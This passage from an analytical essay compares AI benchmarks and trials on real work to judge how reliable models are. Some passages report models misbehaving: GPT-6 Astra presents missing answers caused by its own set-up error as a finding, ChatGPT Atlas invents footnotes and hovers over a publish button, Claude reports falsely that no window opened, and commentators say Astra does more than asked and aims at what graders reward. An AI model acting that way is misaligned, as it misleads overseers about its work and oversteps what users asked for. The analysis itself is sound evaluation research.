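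The make-up of DeepMind's screening panel may also have slightly widened the gap between Fable and Astra. But the biggest cause of Fable's result is probably a weakness with pictures. The main alternative explanation is scattered errors.

### 74 percent on two different scales

Fable 5.2 scored 74.2 percent on HLE and 73.7 percent on HFE. The two scores measure almost entirely different things, single answers to expert questions on HLE and dependable answers to easy questions on HFE, so their closeness doesn't mean the model is about equally good at both.

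On HLE, Fable's 74.2 percent means that it matched the official answer on about 1,855 of the 2,500 questions, with one attempt at each. On HFE, its 73.7 percent means that it got credit for about 100 of the 136 families. It got no credit for the other 36 or so, though it may have given 15 right answers out of 16 in each.

If DeepMind marked HFE by the share of single answers that are right, as the organisers of HLE do, Fable would score at least 73.7 percent and probably more than 90. Now suppose the organisers of HLE wrote three variants of each question and required 16 right answers out of 16 for each family of four. If Fable had the same 74.2 percent chance on every answer, it would pass less than 1 percent of the families. If it always got the same questions and all their variants right, it would still pass 74.2 percent. Its real score would be somewhere in between.

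A one-point gain takes 25 more right answers on HLE, but one or two more families on HFE. A developer might gain those families by fixing a single fault in a model, such as losing count when mugs overlap. The same fix would do almost nothing for the model's HLE score.

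## Experiments that repeat or reword other tests

Google DeepMind picked the questions in Humanity's First Exam (HFE) partly because models had got them wrong, so the exam's results can't show how inconsistent models are on other questions. Other researchers have studied this by repeating or rewording questions from existing benchmarks.

### Rewording school arithmetic

GSM8K is a set of arithmetic word problems for schoolchildren. In *Revealing What Benchmark Scores Hide*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested 21 models on 902 of the problems in several wordings, typically seven. The median score was 93.8 percent on the original wording, 77.8 percent when a model had to get a problem right in every wording, and 97.8 percent when getting it right in one wording was enough. These medians may come from different models.

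So on about a fifth of the problems, the typical model was right in some wordings and wrong in others. At 93.8 percent accuracy, a model would get about 64 percent of problems right in all seven wordings if its errors fell at random, and 93.8 percent if they all fell on the same problems. The actual strict score is roughly midway between these two figures.

The gap appeared on all six benchmarks in the study (medians across models):

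| Benchmark | Original wording | Every wording | At least one wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 93.8% | 77.8% | 97.8% |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 84.0% | 68.9% | 93.4% |
| BFCL (calling software tools) | 74.2% | 58.2% | 84.1% |
| MMLU (school and university subjects) | 70.6% | 46.1% | 87.2% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 49.3% | 18.5% | 76.6% |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 2.9% | 0.5% | 6.5% |

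TruthfulQA uses questions meant to lead models into repeating popular errors, so it isn't a neutral example. The lenient score also means little on a multiple-choice test. MMLU gives four options, and a model that made a new random guess for each of seven wordings would be right at least once on 87 percent of the questions, the same as the median in the table.

Some of the gap on GSM8K may come from rewordings that changed the problem. GPT-4.1 mini wrote the rewordings, and other language models checked that they kept the meaning. People who reviewed a sample agreed with the checks 97.7 percent of the time. If the other 2.3 percent of rewordings did change the problem, and each problem had six rewordings, about 13 percent of the problems would include at least one faulty version. A slightly altered problem often still has the same answer, so the effect on the strict score is probably much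 smaller.

The choice of models matters more. Most were small or old, and the main tests left out the reasoning modes some offer. Moving to a larger model in the same family raised accuracy on GSM8K from 88.0 to 94.6 percent and the strict score from 67.7 to 81.0, averaged over ten such steps, so the gap shrank from about 20 points to 14. For GPT-6.2 Astra on HFE, the gap between single attempts and 16 right answers out of 16 is only 5.4 points. Today's best models would probably show a small gap on GSM8K as well, but the study is strong evidence that a gap can arise on ordinary questions.

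Reasoning didn't always help. When Faghih and colleagues turned on reasoning in six sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3, the average strict score rose by about 8 points on GSM8K but fell by 11 on MMLU. Accuracy on MMLU fell by only 3 points.

Models would give some inconsistent answers even if nobody changed the wording. To separate this from the effect of rewording, the researchers had four models answer each question five times in each of seven wordings. In 11 of 12 comparisons, answers to different wordings disagreed more often than repeated answers to one wording. For example, when Qwen-3 8B answered a TruthfulQA question twice, one answer was right and the other wrong 6.6 percent of the time with the same wording and 17.2 percent of the time with different wordings.

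Testing a model five times on a single wording therefore overstates its reliability. Spreading the five attempts over five wordings lowered the chance of five right answers by 0.5 to 11.3 points. This is good support for DeepMind's decision to test variants as well as repeats, although HFE's variants also change the objects and the layout, which may matter more than the wording.

Accuracy is still a decent guide to consistency when models are far apart, since it ranks them in much the same order as the strict score. But it is a poor guide when they are close, because among pairs of models within 3 points of each other, the more accurate one had the lower strict score about a quarter of the time.

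In an earlier study, *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) asked 34 models nearly 53,000 multiple-choice questions, each in its original wording and five new ones. Depending on the benchmark, the average model gave different answers to different wordings of between 15 and 30 percent of the questions. The ranking of the models hardly changed, but most scored lower on the reworded questions, including 28 of the 34 on MMLU.

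Lunardi and colleagues suspect that models had seen the original questions in training, especially those from older benchmarks. The evidence is thin, because the link with a benchmark's age was weak and rests on only six benchmarks. Faulty rewordings could also have caused the fall, since GPT-4o mini wrote the rewordings and the researchers had not yet checked them by hand. Faghih and colleagues, who threw out rewordings that failed their checks, found no such fall on MMLU, where their groups of models averaged about half a point higher across all wordings than on the original.

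The models in the 2025 study also had to reply with only an option number, without working anything out first, so the figures probably overstate how often a modern chatbot would change its answer.

The study does show why consistency alone is a bad target. Among the smaller models, the more consistent ones tended to be less accurate. Several of the weakest scored about 24 percent, roughly what a model would get by choosing the same option every time. HFE gives credit only for correct answers, so it doesn't reward consistency alone.

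### Running the same test again

*ReasonBENCH* (Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues, 2025) ran 12 models 30 times each on six tasks, including Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), without changing anything between runs. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, OpenAI's o4-mini beat its nearest rival, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, in 88 percent of paired runs. A single run of each model would therefore have had about a one in eight chance of failing to show that o4-mini was better.

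The researchers also broke down all the variation in the models' results. Differences between whole runs explained only 0.6 percent of it. This suggests that a single run gives a dependable total, but totals can stay steady while individual answers change. Answers that flip from run to run would fall in the unexplained part of the variation, which was about a quarter. The researchers left the variation within single questions for later work, so the study doesn't show how much of an HLE score consists of answers that the model would give again.

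Potatmitis and colleagues set GPT-4.1 Nano's temperature to zero on a selection of tasks, but its scores still varied about as much as before. Temperature controls how much chance enters into the choice of each word, and at zero the model always takes the most likely one. The remaining differences probably come from the hardware. A server processes many users' requests together, and the size of the batch can change how it rounds numbers, and this can alter which of two nearly tied words the model picks. When Faghih and colleagues reran four models on GSM8K with the most likely word chosen each time, only 1.2 to 2.3 percent of the answers changed between right and wrong.

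Running a test on different days adds other sources of variation. In *GardenBench*, Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues (2026) describe a test of just over 100 questions about things such as transit maps, bird photos and simple ciphers, cheap enough to run daily. They tested 16 models between 17 and 31 August 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 73 percent and its older GPT-5.5 averaged 72, and their order changed from one day to another.

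The researchers see this as a reason to test every day. But with about 100 questions, a one-point lead is roughly one answer, so chance could easily produce the swaps. To save money, they also ran several of the top models, including these two, less than daily. Two weeks of such data can't show whether a company changed its model during that time.

GardenBench also marks an answer wrong if it takes more than five minutes. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 ran out of time on 8 percent of its tasks. Most users would call that a failure, but HFE leaves such problems out.

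In some jobs, the main problem is that models fail to finish the task. *Beyond accuracy* tested twelve models, three times each, as tools for automating medical assessment. Most were highly accurate whenever they completed the task, but several that looked excellent in one run failed outright in another. Three runs can expose an undependable tool, but they are too few to show that a tool is dependable. A tool that failed four times in ten would still complete all three runs about a fifth of the time.

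### When the question is at fault

A model can also lose marks because the question is bad. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) re-examined 15 older benchmarks, many of which researchers had largely abandoned as solved. They gave each question to several leading models and checked by hand every question that at least one model missed. They corrected wrong official answers and removed questions that were ambiguous or self-contradictory.

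One of the removed GSM8K problems begins with ten stalls of cows and then divides some new cows among twenty stalls. A model has to use one number or the other, and the official answer matches only one of them. If it uses ten on the first attempt and twenty on the second, it will look inconsistent even though the question is at fault. If a question's official answer is wrong, a model can look unable to solve it even when it answers correctly.

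Vendrow and colleagues list 27 faulty problems, or 9 percent, in a sample of 300 from GSM8K (their introduction gives the figure as 5 percent). The 24 models they tested averaged 10.1 errors on the original sample and 5.2 on the 274 problems that remained, so about half of the apparent errors came from faulty questions. That share was 77 percent on SVAMP, another set of arithmetic problems, but only 10 percent on a test of what a pronoun refers to.

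The rest of the errors were real, and some were systematic. An early version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet had to work out how many six-seat buses a school needed. It divided correctly, got exactly 737, and added another bus because "we can't have a fraction of a bus". On similar problems whose answer was a prime number, it made this mistake 20 percent of the time. The models date from January 2025 or earlier, so their error rates are weak evidence about current ones. Each model answered each question only once, so the study measured accuracy on easy questions but not consistency.

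Its method also misses errors in the official answers when every model gives the same wrong answer, because nobody then inspects the question. Even so, a hand-checked test of this kind is a better basis for claims about reliability than an unchecked one.

The same doubt applies to the 16-point gap that Faghih and colleagues found on GSM8K. Wrong official answers can't explain much of it, because they lower the score for every wording. Ambiguous problems could explain more, if different wordings lead a model to different readings. Repeating the experiment on the problems that Vendrow and colleagues kept would show how much of the gap remains.

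### Agents that work in several steps

Agents have more chances to go wrong, because they take a series of actions with tools. In τ-bench, the 2024 test for which Yao and colleagues devised pass^k, an agent deals with a simulated customer and changes records in a database. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o completed 61 percent of the shop tasks on a single attempt, but only 25 percent when it had to succeed eight times out of eight. Random failures at the same rate would have left only about 2 percent, so there were some tasks that the agent could complete repeatedly.

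Khanal and colleagues tested how task length affects models' success. They gave ten open-weight models three attempts at each of 396 tasks, which would take a person from under five minutes to more than two hours. Average success fell from 76.3 percent on the shortest tasks to 52.1 percent on the longest.

Length wasn't the only cause. A score that gives credit for partly finished work fell from 0.90 to 0.44 on software tasks, but only from 0.74 to 0.71 on document processing. Some documents that would take a person most of an hour needed only four to eight actions from an agent, so hours of human work may be the wrong way to measure how long a task is for a machine.

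These are averages over single attempts, so they don't show the effect on consistency. An average of 52.1 percent is compatible with three successes out of three on anything from 14 to 52 percent of the tasks. Khanal and colleagues report that the variance of the results grows on longer tasks, most of all for the strongest models, but this growth follows almost entirely from the changes in the averages. For results that are either right or wrong, with a success rate of p, the variance is p(1 − p), which is largest when p is one half. The success rate of one strong model, MiniMax M2.5, fell from 93.9 percent on the shorter tasks to 83.2 percent on the longer ones. That drop alone would multiply the variance by 2.4, compared with the reported factor of 2.6.

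In the Chinese-chess experiment by Chai and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro won 57 percent of its games from the positions where it won at least once. Its wins were spread over the three attempts almost as if each game were the toss of a slightly weighted coin. It played the reference first move in 45.1 percent of all its games, so an HLE-style test that asked only for the best move would have made the model look about twice as good as it was.

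In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, the broadest study of agents, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) concluded that two years of rapid progress in accuracy had brought only small gains in reliability. They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, with GPT-5.5 among the newest, on τ-bench's airline tasks and on GAIA, a set of 165 tasks that involve browsing the web and handling files. Each agent did every task five times as written. The researchers also reworded the instructions in five ways and made some of the tools fail on purpose.

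Their measure of consistency can fall when an agent improves. If an agent succeeds on a share p of its attempts at a task, its consistency on that task is (2p − 1)². This is 1 if it always succeeds or always fails, 0.36 if it succeeds four times in five, and 0.04 if it succeeds three times in five. An agent that goes from never completing a task to completing it 80 percent of the time becomes much more useful, and its chance of five successes in a row rises from zero to about a third, but its consistency falls from 1 to 0.36.

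Rabanser and colleagues chose this to keep reliability separate from ability. It is the right choice for some users, such as a manager who can plan around an agent that always fails at refunds. But it means that their consistency measure can improve slowly while pass^k or HFE's main score improves rapidly. It may also help explain why they often found smaller models to be at least as consistent as larger ones.

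Their results on rewording don't depend on that formula. Most agents coped well when a tool timed out or returned an error, but many did noticeably worse when someone reworded the request. This agrees with the studies of single questions and is a problem for businesses, which can test their tools before launch but can't control how customers write.

The study also tested how faulty tasks affected its results. An earlier audit had found mistakes in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so the researchers relied on the other 26 and compared the results with those for the full set. Accuracy was clearly higher without the faulty tasks, which had made the agents look less capable than they were. The agents' confidence also matched their results better, because they were no longer marked wrong when they were sure of a correct answer. Their consistency did not reliably improve, so the faulty tasks apparently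 did not cause the inconsistency. However, each of the 26 tasks is worth almost 4 points, so the comparison could have missed a modest improvement in consistency.

### What people expect a model to get right

A reader who learns that a model scored 74 percent on HLE may assume it can count coffee mugs. That assumption may do harm, depending on what people then ask the model to do.

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people who have seen what a model gets right or wrong judge where else it will succeed. They collected about 19,000 examples of these judgements across 79 tasks and found regular patterns that software could learn to predict. The models' performance did not always fit those patterns. When mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse than weaker ones on the questions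 people chose to give them.

A model that is at least as good as another at everything can still leave its user worse off, if its success at a hard task leads them to trust it with a job it does badly. Say a right answer saves the user $1 and a wrong one costs $20. The user has seen a weak model fail at something hard, so they trust it only with 100 spelling questions. It gets 99 right, and they come out $79 ahead. A stronger model does equally well on the spelling questions, but it has also solved a hard physics problem in front of them, so they give it 100 photos to count objects in as well. It counts correctly in 90 of them, which loses the user $110 and turns their $79 gain into a $31 loss.

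The user's reasoning had some support, since Vendrow and colleagues found that more capable models generally made fewer mistakes on easy questions too. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, found that questions that were easy for people were also easy for models. But making the models larger and training them to be more helpful had not produced a range of easy questions on which users could rely on them. Difficulty was a fair guide to which questions a model was more likely to get right, but users still had to check the answers to easy ones.

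Both studies are from 2024, and many people have since had years of practice with chatbots. Some will have learned that a model can be very good at mathematics and poor at reading a diagram. Others may trust the models more because they now see fewer mistakes.

People in the study by Vafa and colleagues also reacted to a model's performance on particular questions, not to a total score. A percentage on an exam that most readers have never seen could have a stronger effect or almost none. An experiment could test this by giving one group a model's HLE score, a second group its HFE score and a third group neither, then asking all three to bet on the model's answers to everyday questions. If the first group lost the most money, the worry about HLE scores would be justified.

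## Trials on real work and reports from users

Epoch AI, the research group that combines many benchmarks into one index of ability, has also tested AI on its own work. In October 2026 it gave six leading models 11 tasks in five areas: designing graphics, writing short research reports, building interactive data tools, researching AI data centres and planning research. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, about as much background as a new employee would get, and one attempt at each task with no human help (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*).

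Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) and Humanity's First Exam (HFE) consist of self-contained questions, each with one right answer. Epoch's tasks require the model to find the relevant material, choose its tools and work out what a good result would look like.

### Work that an employer would accept

Epoch graded the models' work against a rubric listing what it would expect from an employee doing the same task. The two highest-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the items on average, according to *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026). Epoch would hand a task over to a model only if the model met every item.

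In November, Epoch tested the two leaders' successors, along with four other models. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six met the employee standard, even though Fable 5.2 is first on HLE-Diamond, the refined version of HLE, and GPT-6.2 Astra is first on HFE.

The 65 percent average doesn't show how many tasks the models could finish. A model that did seven of the 11 tasks perfectly and failed completely at the other four would average about 64 percent, and Epoch could stop doing those seven tasks. A model that met about two thirds of the items on every task would have nearly the same average but finish none of them. The results were closer to the second case, since Hong and colleagues write that Epoch would have rejected or sent back every task if a person had submitted it. They also warn that the models may have met mostly the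 easier items, so 65 percent doesn't mean that AI is 65 percent of the way to doing the job.

Unfinished work from an AI can save time only if somebody can find and fix the faults faster than they could do the work themselves. In a smaller trial described in Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), the Epoch researcher Anson Ho asked Claude Opus 4.5 to write an article about a survey and gave it about 40 comments over two rounds. The result still had so many small errors that Ho would rather have started again.

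Epoch dropped the task of making a basic chart from the October trial because Fable 5.1 could already produce an acceptable one on the first try most of the time. Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. That success rate would be a poor result on HFE, but a person can see at a glance that a chart is wrong and ask for another.

Dropping the chart task also lowered Epoch's scores, much as removing questions that models could answer lowered scores on HLE and HFE. A model that averaged 65 percent over the remaining 11 tasks would have averaged about 68 percent over 12 if Epoch had kept the chart task and the model had earned full marks on it.

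The test was also small, with 11 tasks and one attempt at each. A model that could complete nearly a quarter of such tasks would have a 5 percent chance of failing all 11. The trial is good evidence that these models can't yet do most of Epoch's work unaided, but it can't show whether they would succeed at one task in 10 or one in 100. Epoch's work is also unusual, and models might be able to do many of the jobs at a company with more routine work.

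### Slips, missing knowledge and poor judgement

In one of the October tasks, GPT-6 Astra had to run a pilot experiment on other AI models. It set their token limit too low, so 22 percent of the runs ended without an answer. Astra then presented the missing answers as a key finding about what the models could do.

The low limit was a slip, or perhaps Astra did not know how much text the other models needed to produce. Counting the unfinished runs as failures was the second mistake, and a worse one. If a model was right in 90 percent of its finished runs, this would cut its score to about 70 percent. A careful researcher who saw so many blank answers would have suspected the set-up first.

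Fable 5.1 made a different kind of mistake, one of design judgment, when Epoch asked it to make a graphic. Although it had many examples of Epoch's style, it put so much information on the chart that Epoch rejected it. Epoch's own designer made a clean, simple version.

The table classifies these failures and some from Ho's February 2026 trial. The last column is a judgement about which exam, if any, tests for a similar failure.

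| What went wrong | Model or tool | Kind of failure | Exam that might have given warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set a limit that left 22% of runs without an answer | GPT-6 Astra | Slip or missing knowledge | Neither |
| Took the missing answers for a finding | GPT-6 Astra | Poor judgement of evidence | Neither |
| Crammed too much into a chart | Claude Fable 5.1 | Poor judgement of what Epoch wanted | Neither |
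| Left some survey questions out of an article | Claude Opus 4.5 | Slip | HFE |
| Explained a survey result without any support | Claude Opus 4.5 | Invention in place of knowledge | HLE, through its calibration scores |
| Rebuilt an economic model that gave the wrong predictions | Claude Code | Technical error | HLE, but only weakly |

Astra's experiment illustrates why HLE's organisers didn't treat a high score as proof of research ability. HFE never requires a model to check its own earlier work, because each prompt starts afresh.

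Ho's trial produced many simple errors and fabrications, while the October examples are mostly failures of judgement. That could mean newer models make fewer simple errors, but the tasks were different, and Hong and colleagues presumably chose failures that would interest readers. A few examples also can't show what made up the missing 35 percent. Their general finding is better evidence. They found that models did well on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, and worse on open-ended work. Mantell and Stewart add that open-weight models struggled even with the well-defined tasks.

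### Mollick on simple errors

Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship who writes about using AI, tried Fable 5.2 before its release. He writes in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026) that the unevenness of AI "is no longer about simple errors or hallucinations".

Mollick's evidence comes from a few ambitious projects. Fable turned a tiny USB keyboard with a few light-up keys into a game console on its first try, apparently without any public instructions to follow. It also planned a business that would tell equipment sellers about park and water projects before cities invited bids. To produce the first issues, it read public agendas from 201 local governments. Mollick would have been impressed to get this from a team of MBA students, but stopped before finding out whether Fable could run the business.

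The third project was a website about a notoriously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. Mollick checked the site, partly with other AI models, and found no major errors, but it had other faults. Fable's first version was accurate but joyless, and its next attempt was a children's game about ringing bells. When Mollick asked it to explain the rhythm and word choice of the poems, it wrote confident readings without considering what Auden had said about them. Fable fixed each fault within minutes, but only after it was pointed out.

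Google DeepMind released HFE two weeks later, and Fable 5.2 failed about a quarter of its question families. This conflicts with Mollick's claim less than it seems. Most of the errors on HFE come from pictures, whereas Mollick's projects were mainly text and code. On HFE a model's first answer is also final, but on the Auden site Fable used critic agents to go over every word and fact-checkers to compare the claims with the sources. If Fable wrote 300 factual statements and got 97 percent of them right, nine would be wrong. If the checkers caught 90 percent of those, about one error would remain on a large website, and Mollick could easily miss it or not count it as major.

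In the post, Mollick was also judging the model by a different standard, namely whether AI is as good as most human experts at most intellectual work on a computer. Human experts make slips too, as DeepMind's human raters did on HFE.

So Mollick is probably right about finished work in text and code that the model has had a chance to check. But the claim is too strong as a general statement about the models, because even the best model on HFE gets about 2 percent of easy questions wrong.

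An anecdote from August 2026 also counts against it, though the model involved is older. In AGI Friday's *Fable Falls On Its Face*, a user who had praised Claude Fable 5 describes a question that Fable got wrong and Google's Gemini got right. Sol, then the best released GPT model, answered it correctly on some trials but not others. A few weeks earlier, Fable had resolved the Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem in algebra. The user concluded that there was "a lot of randomness and unreliability".

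Fable 5 had set a record on HLE, according to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, so its score would not have predicted this failure. Repeating easy questions, as DeepMind does, is a better way to find a model like Sol that is right only some of the time. But one surprising failure is little evidence of how often a model fails.

### Mowshowitz on what users want

The model that leads HFE, GPT-6.2 Astra, has drawn a different complaint from Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI. *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes the model as highly intelligent but very low in wisdom. Mowshowitz writes that it can solve extremely hard problems but has extreme difficulty working out what the user wanted, and that it tends to do more than the user asked for and to aim at whatever an AI grader would reward. Mowshowitz still finds the model very useful when someone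 can set up the work to require no wisdom.

This is compatible with Astra's first place on HFE, because each HFE prompt, such as the question about steaming coffee mugs, makes clear what the model has to do. The exam tests whether models follow strict instructions, but not whether they can infer unstated ones.

A manager might ask a model to tidy up a spreadsheet before a meeting, wanting even columns and readable dates. If the model also merges duplicate customers and rewrites the formulas, the manager will have to undo those changes even if they contain no mistakes. Neither HFE nor HLE can detect when a model does more than it was asked.

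Some people think the complaints about Astra are mostly about how unpleasant it is to work with. The research firm SemiAnalysis runs GDPx, a benchmark of 206 difficult tasks in fields such as chip design, law, finance and biology. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, put Astra first with 19.3 percent and Fable 5.2 second with 16.4 percent. They agree that OpenAI's new models are extremely unpleasant to work with, but argue that online opinion reflects how pleasant a model is, because most people posting don't have problems hard enough to test its intelligence. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also said the company had more work to do on making the models nice to work with.

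GDPx can't settle the disagreement, because if Astra is unusually good at pleasing graders, as Mowshowitz believes, it should do well on a graded benchmark even if it frustrates its users. Kan and colleagues similarly suggest that Astra is unpleasant because OpenAI pushed reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful results) very far while using poor examples of good responses. They are guessing from outside the company, but their explanation would account for both the high scores and the complaints.

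One result counts against Mowshowitz. On GDPx's alignment tasks, which test whether a model acts as people would want, Astra scored 37.6 percent, while the previous best model, Fable 5.2, scored 9.3 percent. SemiAnalysis says much of the gain came from health care and insurance tasks, where Astra asked permission before acting and did not leak personal data. Asking first is a large part of understanding what a user wants. Mowshowitz quotes the result but doubts that such tests measure alignment well.

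Even if Kan and colleagues are right about Astra's intelligence, their defence doesn't help someone with ordinary work. A person who wants a tidy spreadsheet doesn't need a model that can design chips, and is worse off when the model does too much.

User opinion also doesn't simply follow HFE's ranking. Astra came first on HFE, but Mowshowitz reports that most users who gave feedback disliked it. Gemini 4 Neon came third and many people praise it, although Kan and colleagues call it overrated and rank it sixth on GDPx, with 10.1 percent.

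The reports on Fable 5.2 fit the two exams' results a little better. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, recommends it for difficult, complex or long jobs and expects it to be no better than Claude Opus 5.5 for most everyday ones. That fits a model that does better on expert questions than on easy ones. Anthropic similarly suggests Opus 5.5 for most tasks and the small Haiku 5.5 for the simplest high-volume work, such as sorting messages, but this advice probably has as much to do with cost as with mistakes. Mowshowitz prefers Opus for editing because it edits better, which HFE also doesn't measure.

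None of these people took a controlled sample. Mollick chose the projects and knew which model was doing them. Mowshowitz collects reactions from people who chose to post them, and people may be more likely to post after a model wastes their time than after it gives them a decent summary. Users also compare a new model with the last one they used, so a mostly reliable model can get bad reviews if its predecessor was easier to work with.

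A fairer test would let a few hundred people choose their tasks and randomly assign each person a model without saying which. They would write the requests in their own words and later report whether they had used the results. The researchers could count how many failures came from wrong facts, slips or misunderstood requests. Mollick's and Mowshowitz's claims both concern this mix of failures, which overall scores don't show.

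### Long professional tasks

Agents' Last Exam covers a much wider range of work than Epoch's trial. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, created it in 2026 with more than 300 experts. The College Fix's *‘Far from human level’* (2026) reports that the exam has more than 1,500 tasks from 55 occupations and that popular models scored below 25 percent.

When Agents' Last Exam launched in June, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 led with a pass rate of 24.0 percent and Claude Fable 5 came third with 22.0, according to The Executive Brief's *GPT-5.5 tops Agents' Last Exam with 24.0%*. Many models passed none of the hardest tasks. Clauday's *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) gives GPT-5.5 a score of 26.2 percent. The difference may come from changes to the test, which its makers designed to keep growing. Clauday also gives an average of 2.6 percent on the hardest tier, which is consistent with many models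 scoring zero if a few passed some of the tasks.

These scores are too old to describe the models that lead HFE and HLE today. When OpenAI released GPT-6.2, it published a newer comparison on Agents' Last Exam in a set of graphs on professional work. Mowshowitz found that on most of the graphs, the Claude and GPT-6.2 models had similar top scores, but the GPT-6.2 models reached a given score at a much lower price.

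The Center for AI Safety, one of the two organisations behind HLE, also tests AI agents on freelance work. Its Remote Labor Index consists of real projects in areas such as architecture, video and data analysis, and human judges compare each result with a paid professional's work. *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Fable 5 did at least as well as the professional on 15.8 percent of projects, compared with 8.3 percent for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3 percent for GPT-5.5. When the index first came out, the best agent reached 2.5 percent. Fable 5.2 has since made another large gain, which Mowshowitz takes as proof that it can do work AI previously could not.

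Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 were almost level on Agents' Last Exam, but Fable 5 did two and a half times as well on the freelance projects. If two broad tests of professional work can give such different comparisons of the same models, a test of short questions is unlikely to predict results on either one closely. Fable 5, for example, got 53 percent on HLE but did acceptable work on fewer than one in six freelance projects.

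Failures on freelance work also seem to have mixed causes. According to a reader's comment under Hong and colleagues' article, 45.6 percent of failures on the index were work below a professional standard, and 35.7 percent were incomplete or malformed files. These figures are second-hand and apparently refer to earlier agents. But file problems like these are closer to the elementary mistakes HFE tests for than to a lack of expertise.

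All these results depend on the agent software as well as the model. On Agents' Last Exam, GPT-5.5 ran in Codex, OpenAI's program for letting a model work with files and tools, and Fable 5 ran in Anthropic's Claude Code. The Center for AI Safety also gave the newer models better agent software, so the rise from 2.5 to 15.8 percent is not due to the models alone.

Such software can also cause failures. When Anthropic's safeguards made Fable 5 refuse a question, customers could choose to have Opus 4.8 answer it instead. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that Vals AI, a company that tests models, got 93 percent on a set of graduate-level science questions with this option, but 56 percent when it counted refusals as failures. Biologists using the same model could therefore get very different results depending on this setting.

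### Invented footnotes and a publish button

Ho's trial in February 2026 is the best-documented case here of a released product failing at an elementary step. Ho wanted an AI agent to move a finished article from Google Docs to Substack, a newsletter service, and to Epoch's website. The job requires no expertise and normally takes about two hours of copying, formatting and attaching images.

Claude, working in the Chrome browser, clicked on the File menu and reported that no window had opened, although Ho could see it opening. It then copied the text one block at a time. After a restart it did worse, scrolling down the page and reading the article from successive screenshots.

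ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser, copied the main text. But it didn't use Substack's footnote feature, left out some of the footnotes and made up the rest. At one point its cursor was over the button that would have published the article to more than 10,000 subscribers. It didn't click, and Ho, who was watching, stepped in.

Ho could not have predicted these errors from an HLE score, because knowing more about bird anatomy or advanced mathematics doesn't help a model copy a footnote. An HFE score, had the exam existed, might have given some warning that the model would miss an open window, since most errors on HFE are also failures of perception. It would have been a weaker guide to the invented footnotes. HFE has questions with false premises but doesn't require a model to carry a long text from one program to another, and models may invent text only when they have lost track of the original.

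A more specific warning had already come from METR, a group that evaluates AI agents. Epoch AI cites its finding that the tasks models can complete are 40 to 100 times shorter for work that involves looking at a screen and clicking than in METR's main results. At the larger ratio, a model that could handle five-hour programming tasks would manage about three minutes of this kind of work. Anyone planning to automate a publishing job would have learned more from this finding than from either exam.

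Agents have since become much better at using screens. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, compared with 65.7 percent for its earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. In another Epoch test, models played the card-based strategy game Slay the Spire for long stretches, which partly required clicking the right things on the screen. GPT-6 Astra won 98 percent of its runs at the basic difficulty, according to Mantell and Stewart. Some wrong clicks probably do little harm in a game, because the player can recover in later turns.

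HFE has to give a wrong colour and a wrong total the same weight because nobody acts on the answers. In Ho's job, a missing footnote would have taken a few minutes to fix, but clicking "publish" too early would have embarrassed the whole organisation, because Epoch could not have recalled an email to 10,000 people. Requiring a person's approval would have prevented early publication with almost no extra work, whichever model did the copying.
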